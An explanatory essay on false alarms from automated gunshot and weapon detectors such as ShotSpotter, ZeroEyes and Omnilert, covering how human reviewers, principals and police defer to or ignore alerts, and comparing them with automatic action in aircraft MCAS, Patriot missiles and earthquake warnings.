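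Police can still reduce the burden of false alerts by treating doubtful ones as less urgent. In Durham, alerts for only one or two shots made up 60% of the total but 30% of those that police confirmed. Cook and Soliman suggest giving them lower priority and raising it again if somebody calls 911. Similarly, among Fayetteville alerts without a call, those for a single shot or "probable gunfire" made up 56% of the total but produced only 37% of the casings. With lower priority, police would respond more slowly to some real shootings, including a few in which one bullet has hit somebody.

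### When the gunfire is a firework

In January 2024, Chicago officers answering a ShotSpotter alert fired at a boy who had fireworks, but missed him. A city can spread lost officer hours and slower dispatch over thousands of alerts, but the harm from this mistake would have fallen mostly on one boy.

An alert can make this kind of mistake more likely, even if officers mean to be careful. Suppose a firework triggers an alert and another goes off as the patrol car pulls up. To the officers, the second bang seems to confirm the alert, but it adds very little evidence because both bangs came from the same fireworks. Without the alert, they might have considered fireworks first.

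Police killed Adam Toledo in 2021 while responding to a correct alert. Somebody had fired a gun, so his death doesn't count as a harm from false alarms. But it shows that sending armed officers to a suspected shooting is dangerous even when the alert is correct, and better microphones would therefore remove only part of the risk.

How officers respond also matters. Durham normally sent two cars without lights or sirens, and officers were under orders not to detain or arrest anyone based solely on an alert. Nobody filed a complaint about a ShotSpotter response during the trial year, and most of the 30 residents in focus groups run by the Wilson Center for Science and Justice hadn't noticed any change in how police responded to gun crime. These results are encouraging, but Durham had only about 1,040 alerts that year, while Chicago was sending officers to that many every two weeks. One year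 in Durham can't show that its rules would prevent a shooting that might happen once in tens of thousands of alerts.

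## Do people question the alerts they receive?

People sometimes question alerts, but involving a person doesn't ensure that anyone tests them. ShotSpotter's reviewers overrule the software about one time in ten. In Maryland, armed police handcuffed a teenager over a camera alert that school safety staff had cancelled 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Officers in Chicago have cited past alerts, confirmed or not, as a reason to search people. *Deference* means accepting an alert without testing it against other evidence. Psychologists have produced deference in many experiments, and they have also produced the opposite mistake, in which people ignore a correct alarm.

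### Less than a minute to decide

*ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, an Associated Press report, describes the confidential 19-page manual that ShotSpotter's reviewers use. David Valdez, a former police officer who supervised one of the company's review centres, wrote it in 2021. Reviewers consider whether the bangs have the rhythm of gunfire, whether the sound wave looks like "a sideways Christmas tree" and whether they feel 100% certain. If the audio is compelling enough, it can override the other factors. Two careful reviewers could follow these instructions and still disagree about whether a sound was gunfire.

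The company prefers to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know guns, and musicians, who have trained ears. New reviewers listen to hundreds of recordings of gunfire and may visit a rifle range. That should help them recognise a gunshot, but telling one from a distant firecracker is harder. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert at Montana State University, read the manual for the Associated Press and said that some recordings are obvious, but that with others "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

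New York's police asked ShotSpotter not to send them alerts labelled "probable gunfire", so a reviewer who is unsure has to decide whether to call the sound gunfire. Experts worried that this rule, combined with the time limit, would push reviewers towards calling doubtful sounds gunfire. It could also push them the other way, if they take the line about 100% certainty seriously. Either way, New York loses information, because the label did mark the weaker alerts in Fayetteville, and a New York officer sent to an equally doubtful sound doesn't get that warning.

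In 2021 the company said that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time, and that it employed them for the other 10%. It didn't tell the Associated Press whether that ratio still holds. People could take a 10% reversal rate as proof that the reviewers catch mistakes, or as proof that they mostly rubber-stamp. It's neither. Suppose the software labels 1,000 sounds and gets 900 right, and three reviewers each reverse 100 labels:

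| Reviewer | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses only mistakes | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Is right about half the reversals | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| Reverses at random | 10 | 90 | 82% |

All three have the same reversal rate. Reversals raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, and nobody outside the company knows whether they are. The direction of a reversal also matters, because changing "gunfire" to "fireworks" removes an alert and the opposite change creates one.

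In a Chicago murder case, ShotSpotter's software labelled a sound a firecracker with 98% confidence, but a reviewer quickly relabelled it a gunshot, which created an alert. Prosecutors used ShotSpotter data against Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The reviewer may still have been right, because the dismissal didn't settle what the sound was. The software's score would be strong evidence of a firecracker only if about 98% of the sounds that get this score really are firecrackers, and the company has long resisted independent testing.

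Until June 2022, reviewers could also see whether the software had given a sound a high confidence rating as gunfire. The company stopped showing them this rating, saying that other features were more closely related to accurate judgement. The change was probably an improvement, since a reviewer who sees a high rating has less reason to listen carefully.

ShotSpotter says its data from millions of incidents prove that its human reviewers make the whole system more accurate. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether they do and that ShotSpotter should test it. He had worked on a 2022 study in which every human listener identified voices less accurately than software did. Voices aren't gunshots, so that study is a reason to test the reviewers but not to dismiss them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When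 combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pairing tended to help where the people were better than the AI at the task, but it isn't known whether ShotSpotter's reviewers are better than its software.

### The clarinet

In December 2025, reviewers at ZeroEyes, which looks for guns in camera footage, approved an alert triggered by a clarinet. A student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida was walking down a hallway in camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. News 6 reported in *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), citing the police report, that dispatchers then told him the school's cameras had been checked again and the weapon was probably a band instrument.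 He found the student hiding with others in the band room.

Nobody needed new technology to spot the mistake. Somebody looked again, apparently for longer, and saw a clarinet.

The company doesn't accept that it was a mistake. Co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) that sending police was better than not sending them, and that clients want an alert even if the reviewer has only "a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. This policy is coherent and may even be right for a school. But it means that an alert tells police only that the reviewer couldn't rule out a gun. If they think a trained person has confirmed one, they will arrive far more certain than the reviewer was.

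It also means that the review can remove few false alarms beyond the obvious ones. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said that reviewers will err towards calling an object a weapon when a computer has flagged it as a gun and they know that seconds may count. The clarinet case fits that prediction, as does an earlier one in Clute, Texas, where a high school locked down in 2023 after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person with a rifle. But these are cases that reached the news, and they don't give an error rate.

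### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School while they waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged what he was holding. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

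| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

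According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's own monitoring staff reviewed the images before forwarding the alert to the district. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. A second group of reviewers recognized the alert as false within two minutes. The incident became widely known because the process continued after that.

Under the district's rules, only its central safety staff can validate or cancel an alert. Principals receive alerts "for awareness purposes". But the principal also knew a police officer they could phone.

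Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. The principal got the alert by text, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text, which someone enlarging an image could easily miss. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

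The principal's decision is understandable. A picture on a small screen seems to show a student with a gun, and phoning an officer takes a minute and might prevent a massacre. Many people would phone, and a safe procedure has to assume that somebody will. Investigators also couldn't verify the district's claim that it had trained its principals in person, because the district had no attendance records.

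The message changed as people passed it on. Safety staff had dismissed the image, but the principal reported it as an alert, and that report became one of a suspicious person with a weapon. A dispatcher then had no obvious way to connect it with the alert that three officials had cancelled. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the complaint's account of what followed. Eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys. One officer explained, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". These are allegations, but if the second quotation is accurate, that officer understood how dangerous the situation was.

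According to the Inspector General, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to police. Of every 10,000 objects flagged, roughly 400 reached the district and fewer than four needed police. Some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the lawsuit goes too far in describing more than 99% of them as false positives. Still, someone who receives such an alert and knows nothing else should think it very unlikely that police are needed.

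Allen's grandfather suspects that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use a person's race. That doesn't rule out bias, because software can make more errors with some groups even when race isn't an input. Checking for this would require comparing error rates between groups. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called police about white students, which an audit of the software couldn't answer.

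The officer at Lawton Chiles was still searching when he received the correction. Staff at Kenwood had corrected the mistake before anyone called the police, but the officers hadn't seen the cancellation.

### Old alerts as a reason to search someone

Officers can also treat alerts as evidence long after the sounds that triggered them. The Chicago Office of Inspector General searched police reports of street stops from January 2020 to May 2021. It found 1,366 reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but had an event number that matched no alert. It then read 72 of them, choosing one at random from each of the 12 covered districts in each of six quarters.

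In 13 of the 72, the officer named a specific alert in the text. In 10 others, the officer cited how often alerts came from the area, either as part of the reason for the stop or to justify a pat-down during it.

One of these officers was patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" and shone a light into a car parked too far from the kerb. The passenger adjusted his waistband, bent forward and later trembled. The officer patted him down and found no weapon, then searched the car and found an open bottle of cognac. In another case, a man crossing the street gave officers the middle finger. They noticed something heavy in the front pocket of his hoodie and wrote that they believed it might be a gun because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby, but it wasn't one. Officers made an arrest in only one of the ten stops, after a man ran from them and threw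 a loaded gun onto a roof.

American courts let police treat a high-crime area as one reason for suspicion, though it isn't enough by itself. But the number of alerts in an area doesn't show how many crimes happened there. If two blocks each have 20 alerts, and 15 were gunfire on one while 18 were firecrackers on the other, an officer who knows only the number of alerts will think the blocks are equally dangerous. Judged by alerts alone, the block beside the railway line, where reporters found 23 alerts and no reported crimes, would look like a hot spot.

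An alert stays in that total even if a search finds nothing. If the stops that follow turn up cannabis or an open bottle, the area also gains recorded offences, which can justify more patrols. Blocks without microphones can't build up such a record, however many shots people fire there. Even if every alert were correct, the total would describe the area, and officers could infer very little from it about whether a particular pedestrian has a gun.

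The Inspector General's sample is too small to show how common this is. If we treat it as a simple random sample, ten out of 72 is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 24%. Across all 1,366 reports, that would be about 105 to 325 stops in 17 months. This range is rough, because the office took equal numbers from busy and quiet districts. The reports also can't show which officers relied on past alerts without writing it down, or which had already decided to search someone and added the alerts afterwards to strengthen the paperwork. The Inspector General warned against generalising from these cases, but they do establish that some officers reasoned this way and were willing to say so in an official report.

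Police documented stops after 1,056 alerts, about 2% of the total. They patted somebody down after 825 of these alerts and recovered a gun after 152. In one case, officers answering an alert for a single round saw a man walk out from the side of a building and patted him down because of bulges in his pockets. They found a can of malt liquor and a crack pipe and arrested him for drugs, though nothing in their report connected him to a shot.

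### Why people follow a wrong alarm

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students run a simulated flight task using a set of gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but that the aid was not always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it caught the event 59% of the time, while students with only the gauges caught it 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the correct information was on the screen.

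Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but these problems aren't limited to them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that experts as well as beginners became complacent and followed bad advice from machines. Practice didn't cure the complacency, and neither training nor instructions stopped people from following the bad advice. Adding a second person didn't reliably help, because teams made the same mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of this to how people divide their attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, which is sensible on a busy shift as long as the machine is right.

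The problem persists with newer AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases, with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. All 44 had completed a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The study was small and used written cases instead of real patients, but the doctors had more training, and probably more time, than a gunshot reviewer gets.

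In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. So a reviewer who can approve an alert with a click, but has to fill in a form to reject one, will probably approve more false alerts. The study also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

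### Why people ignore a right one

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) threatened volunteers with electric shocks, then cancelled the shocks. The volunteers showed less fear when he repeated the threat. In an emergency, people who are less afraid can respond more slowly or not at all.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The rest answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

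Matching feels reasonable, but it's a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell the real alarms from the false ones. Suppose 75% are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers 75% of them, without any further evidence, is right this often:

(0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 62.5%

Ignoring a wounded person is much worse than searching an empty street, which is a good reason for police to answer gunshot alerts even if most are false.

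Officers can't easily skip alerts where the rules send them to every one. If they put less effort into alerts they distrust, they would probably search for less time instead. They would then find fewer casings, which would lower the confirmation rate and lead other officers to expect even less from the alerts. This loop could explain some of New York's low confirmation rate. Fayetteville's records show no sign of it, though, since officers there stayed about as long after an alert alone as after a 911 call alone.

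Frequent false alarms don't always cause a cry-wolf effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined about 500 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, at five American control centres. Nearly half of the warnings were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings weren't slower to respond to true ones or more likely to ignore them. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time and had often acted before the warning came. They didn't need to decide how much to trust the alarm, because they could see the aircraft for themselves. A patrol officer responding to a gunshot alert has only a dot on a map and can't check the alert this way.

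Some organisations switch a detector off because of its false alarms. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania had agreed to help train a weapons detector called Wi-AI, but disabled it after repeated false alarms about everyday items, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). That may well have been the right decision, but the school also lost any warning the detector might have given of a real gun.

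### How the same alarm produces both

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other, as when a driver ignores an oversensitive parking sensor's beeps but still reverses without looking when it's silent.

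Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested this distinction in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. Volunteers, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automated warning aid. When the aid raised false alarms, people dealt with failures less well because they stopped trusting the warnings. When it missed failures, they did worse at their other tasks because they kept checking the gauges themselves. In a later experiment with McCarley, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses mainly reduced reliance.

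If residents rely on the microphones to detect every shooting and stop calling 911, nobody reports the shootings that the network misses. This can happen even while officers trust the alerts too little.

Compliance also varies from person to person, because it depends on the consequences they would face for a mistake and how easily they can check the alert. Three officials whose job was to judge such images dismissed the Kenwood alert in about two minutes. The principal, who had no such role and couldn't reach the safety staff, passed it on. Both reactions came within a quarter of an hour. When checking is hard, people fall back on a general policy instead of finding out whether the particular alert is true. They may neglect it because "these are always nothing" or defer to it because it's "better safe than sorry".

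Passing an alert through several people can make deference worse, because each has a reason to think that someone else does the real check. The software can have a low alert threshold because a person will review the image. The company's reviewer can forward a doubtful image because the school will decide. The principal can call an officer because the police will check, and the officers draw their guns because somebody has reported a weapon. Omnilert made the first part of this argument after Kenwood, saying that its system had worked as designed by forwarding a possible threat for human review.

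### What a working check needs

*Human confirmation* means that a person must judge the alert before any action follows. It's only worth having if that person can get information the machine didn't have.

In the invented district described earlier, a detector sent 59 alerts, of which 9.5 were real. If a reviewer approves 95% of the real alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 9 real alerts and 5 false ones remain, so precision rises from 16% to 65%. But if the reviewer hears the same recording, and most of the sounds the software mistook for gunfire also convince people, the reviewer might reject only 30% of the false alerts. Precision would then rise to just 21%. Footage from a nearby camera or a call from someone who saw the shooter would help much more than a second judgment of the same recording.

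Checking an alert also takes time, which is hard to spare when somebody may be bleeding. But the check can continue after the alert goes out. In New York, officers took nearly four minutes to arrive, several times as long as the reviewer was given to listen to the sound. Meanwhile, somebody could look at nearby cameras, call residents, and tell the officers what they found. At Lawton Chiles, the officer got the right answer from a second check like this while he was still searching.

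Human review is a check on alerts only if the reviewer can reject them. Chicago's order called for immediate dispatch, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert could do little about it. Formal permission to refuse isn't enough if refusing is harder or riskier than approving. If reviewers would lose their jobs over one missed shooting but never hear about a hundred false alarms, they will approve almost everything. Managers would have to accept reasonable refusals, even those that turn out to be wrong, and make refusing as quick as approving.

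Kenwood's safety staff had that authority and used it well, but their decision didn't reach everyone who could start a response. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. Suppose each has a 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. Then the chance that at least one of them overlooks it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

With three recipients, it would be 14%. The 5% is invented, but the example supports the Inspector General's recommendation that the district reconsider how many people get alerts. The office also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. A safer design would put the cancellation on the image itself, so that an old link wouldn't show the threat as live. Anyone who passes on an alert should also pass on its reference number, so that a dispatcher can check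 whether it still stands. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law in *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

Cancelling a false alert doesn't tell people who already received it that it was false. In 2018, Hawaii wrongly warned everyone of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials cancelled the alert at 8:12 a.m., which stopped further messages, but they had no correction ready for people who were already hiding. They first tried to contact the federal emergency agency at 8:26, and nobody picked up. The correction went out at 8:45, nearly 38 minutes after the original warning, as Civil Beat (2018) reported.

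Somebody also has to measure how often the check fails. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but TechSpot notes that the company has released little data on accuracy or false positives. Omnilert's 96% is the share of detections that the monitoring removed, which doesn't show how many of those removals were correct. A reviewer who carelessly rejected nearly every detection could reach the same figure.

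Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into the scans of real bags, so supervisors know how many each screener misses. The pictures also keep screeners used to seeing threats, which matters because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

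ShotSpotter could do the same by adding recordings of known gunshots and fireworks to its reviewers' queue without warning them, and keeping those recordings from police. It sent about 800 alerts a day in 2021, so a few hundred extra sounds over several months would add little to the reviewers' work. With 300 planted gunshots, a measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The planted fireworks would give the reviewers' false positive rate, and running the same recordings through the software alone would answer Morrison's question.

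## What happens when an alert triggers action with no human decision?

If a machine had taken an irreversible action on every ShotSpotter alert in New York in June 2023, it would have been wrong between 47 and 818 times. Police traced 47 of the month's 940 alerts to something harmless. They found no evidence either way for another 771, so anywhere from none to all of those could also have been false alarms.

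The calculation assumes that the machine would have received the same alerts and acted on every one. A careful designer would have it act only on the clearest sounds, which should reduce the mistakes. But ShotSpotter's reviewers had already approved the 940 alerts. Without that review, the list would have been different and quite possibly worse.

Even the low figure is about three mistakes every two days, so this would be a terrible idea however the argument over the 771 is settled. The machine could also act against someone who hadn't fired, even after a correct alert, because the shooter has usually left by the time anyone arrives.

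What gunshot alerts set off by themselves today is much milder. It is also less automatic than the advertising suggests.

### Drones that fly to the dot

Police in several cities keep drones in docking stations on rooftops or at precincts and fly them to emergencies ahead of patrol cars. SoundThinking (2025) says in a data sheet for police that when a ShotSpotter alert comes in, "the drone automatically launches" and often arrives within one to three minutes. In *DFR Gunshot Response* (2026), the drone maker BRINC calls automated response to machine-generated calls "the new standard".

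Two American police departments that have connected ShotSpotter to drones still have a person decide whether to launch. According to SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*, drones in Pueblo, Colorado, don't launch without approval because somebody has to consider the wind, other flights in the area and whether the drone can reach the location. The city expects to have automatic launch later. In Omaha, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, the alert appears on the drone team's dashboard and a pilot can launch in about 20 seconds. The drone then climbs to 200 feet and flies itself to the location, usually arriving within 90 seconds.

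Both descriptions come from the company that sells the alerts. It presumably wants the connection to look as advanced as possible, so its admission that people still approve the launches is believable.

Montevideo may go further. DroneDJ (2026) reported that FlytBase, a drone software company, had announced a programme with Uruguay's interior ministry in which a nearby drone can take off automatically when ShotSpotter detects gunfire. The announcement describes what the system can do, and a record of actual flights would be better evidence. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for American police, describes dispatch without human involvement as the next stage of these programmes, which suggests that it isn't yet normal.

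In all of these cities, a ShotSpotter reviewer should normally have listened to the sound before the alert went out. So even a fully automatic launch would come after one human judgement, made from a recording in under a minute.

A drone flight is one of the better things to automate. The operator can call the drone back, and the flight collects evidence that the microphones couldn't. On Pueblo's first use of the combined system, the drone arrived soon enough for its thermal camera to pick out where the shell casings lay, although the shooters had gone. If drones often do this, police would confirm more of the real alerts and the uncertainty about the rest would shrink. (Burnt fireworks are warm too, so somebody would still need to look at what was on the ground.)

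The drawbacks are easier to overlook. Sending a drone to every alert in New York in June 2023 would have meant 940 flights over people's homes, and recalling a drone doesn't erase what it has filmed. Omaha has permission for one pilot to control four drones at once. A pilot watching four video feeds has less attention left to judge whether a fifth alert justifies a flight.

Launching a drone in response to an alert is reversible. The greatest risk comes after it reaches the scene, when somebody interprets the video. For example, the camera might show a man walking quickly away from the alert's location. The pilot reports this to officers who already expect a gunman, and they may respond in a way that can't be undone.

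### Schools that lock themselves down

A false alarm is harder to undo at one Colorado school district. According to ASIS International's *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns*, the district's gunshot detection system locks down every site when any one sensor detects a gunshot. Students have learned not to open the door to anyone except police, so everyone waits for an officer to arrive and open it.

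The lockdown starts automatically within seconds, and a person decides only when to end it. The district regarded the lockdown of all sites as a glitch to fix. Until it was fixed, a false alarm in one building could send police to several schools to let people out, and those officers couldn't respond to other calls in the meantime.

At other schools, a person checks the alert before any automatic action. Glassboro, New Jersey, connected the ZeroEyes camera system to the software that manages the district's emergency messages. According to SecurityInformed (2025), the vendors said alerts would trigger this software automatically. ZeroEyes staff check each image first, so someone outside the school makes a decision before the automatic steps begin.

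People can overlook the human decision when they describe a mistake. ZeroEyes reviewers approved an alert over a student's clarinet that led to a school lockdown, but OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the AI system "automatically triggered" the lockdown. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because adding a human reviewer won't help where there already was one.

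Staff can end a lockdown once they know the alarm was false, but they can't undo the half hour that children may have spent hiding from a supposed gunman. Many parents would accept one such false alarm for the sake of a fast response, but they probably wouldn't accept one every month.

### Alerts that nobody reviews

Some vendors see human review mainly as a delay. The Security Industry Association's *Amplifying School Security With Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) argues that sensors relying on outside validation slow down notification and so lose part of the benefit of real-time alerts. Sacramento's police turned down a rival product that would have worked without human review. Officers would have had to drive to the scene to check alerts themselves and, according to the City of Sacramento, contact the vendor about each error in the early months so that the system could improve.

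An alert by itself harms nobody, and a dispatcher can cancel it. Whether it makes sense to skip human review depends on how much time that saves. In New York, the first officers arrived about four and a half minutes after the sound, and removing the review would save at most 43 seconds. But if a gunman is already in a school corridor, an extra 43 seconds could give a teacher time to lock the door.

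SoundThinking seems to want more human involvement in some uses of AI than in others. When SoundThinking (2026) launched Field Agent, an AI assistant that answers questions about gunfire data and drafts briefings, the company called human oversight "foundational" and said that authorised staff should check the assistant's output before acting. Launching a drone over the wrong street is at least as consequential as a wrong briefing, which can mislead a commander.

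None of these automatic actions does serious harm in one step, so we have to look for examples of that in aircraft, air defence and earthquake systems.

### One faulty sensor, more than twenty times

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS was supposed to make the plane handle like older 737s when its nose was unusually high. It tilted part of the tail without any action by the pilots, based on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

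On Lion Air Flight 610, the sensor used by MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, read about 21 degrees too high, according to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. MCAS lowered the nose for up to ten seconds at a time. The captain raised it again with a switch on the control column, and five seconds after he let go, MCAS could start again. This happened more than 20 times before the plane dived into the sea.

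Each MCAS activation was small enough for a pilot to reverse, so it could look tolerable on paper. But the faulty reading persisted, so the software kept acting on it. The captain's corrections should have counted as evidence of a fault, but MCAS activated each time without taking earlier activations or corrections into account.

Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the tail's motor. The fault had also appeared on the same plane's previous flight, when the crew used those switches and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. They didn't record this in the logbook, so the next crew took off without knowing what had worked. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual either.

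Switching off an automated system stops it from acting again but doesn't reverse what it has already done. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew about the switches that cut power to the tail's motor and used them, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. They appear to have restored power to get help from the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

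Boeing had assumed that pilots would react quickly, and safety guidance assumed a response time of about four seconds. In its 2020 report, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and had called the result catastrophic. The test pilot also didn't have to deal with the other warnings that the faulty sensor set off in the two real cockpits.

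American regulators let the plane fly again in November 2020 with three changes to MCAS. It now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle rises, and it can never move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

### A minute to decide whether to fire

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen in total.

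Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry on the Tornado in 2004. The system's software had classified the plane as a radar-homing missile. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, rather than only the ones Iraq might have. The battery also sent a signal asking the plane to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

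The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed the plane was a missile coming for them. The board thought that if they had waited, the plane's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and hadn't taught them to spot false alarms.

The Tornado mistake wasn't fully automatic, because a person made the decision. But the crew had little to go on except the software's classification, and the missing reply seemed to support it. The missing reply was weak evidence, since a friendly plane with broken equipment wouldn't reply either.

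With the F/A-18, it's less clear that anybody chose to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, says that the Patriot's screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It said that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

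The panel's figures show the base-rate problem again. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. With up to 60 Patriot units operating, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

If we count only those nine missiles and the two friendly planes, nine of Patriot's 11 targets were correct, or 82%. That may well be better than ShotSpotter's precision in New York, where the audited lower bound was 13%. But 82% was still too low, because each of the two errors killed the crew of a friendly plane.

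### Trains that slow down before anyone checks

Earthquake warnings are the most reassuring of the three cases. An earthquake sends out a fast wave that rarely does damage, followed by a slower, damaging one. Sensors near the source detect the fast wave, and software estimates the earthquake's size and warns places farther away before the slower wave arrives. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's regional rail operator, receives warnings from ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's West Coast network. If the forecast shaking is above level 4 on a scale of 1 to 12, a server sends the trains a command to slow down.

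Control centre staff and drivers take over afterwards. If the earthquake turns out to be small, trains soon return to normal speed. If it's large, drivers wait for permission to move or creep to the next station, and crews inspect the track.

The disruption is small enough that BART causes it deliberately every quarter, in a test with passengers on board. In its *October 16* (2025) announcement, BART told riders that a drill would automatically slow trains to 27 miles an hour and then briefly stop them. Hoodline (2026) reported delays of up to 20 minutes after a real earthquake in February that required track inspections.

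On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent phone alerts telling people in Nevada and California to drop, cover and hold on for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that hadn't happened. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* reports that this was the first ShakeAlert warning issued without an earthquake, compared with more than 170 issued for real ones since 2019. That is a precision of about 99.4%. Seismologists can be confident of the figure because every instrument for hundreds of miles records an earthquake of that size, whereas a gunshot may leave no evidence.

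The false warning shouldn't have slowed any BART trains, because BART uses a higher threshold for trains than phones need for an alert. An automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025) forecast level 3 shaking for Sacramento, and the Bay Area is farther from Carson City, so the forecast there would have been below BART's threshold.

The cause of the false alert is more worrying than its consequences. Five stations reported shaking, but their agreement was weak evidence of an earthquake. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that three of them gave false readings because of the same malfunctioning communications between Reno and the data centres. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth had picked up city noise.

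Suppose that any one station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a particular moment. If five stations fail independently, the chance that all of them do so together is:

(1/1,000)⁵ = 1 in a million billion

If three of them share a link that fails just as often, only three separate things have to go wrong:

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the shared link makes the false alarm a million times more likely, whether or not anyone notices the link.

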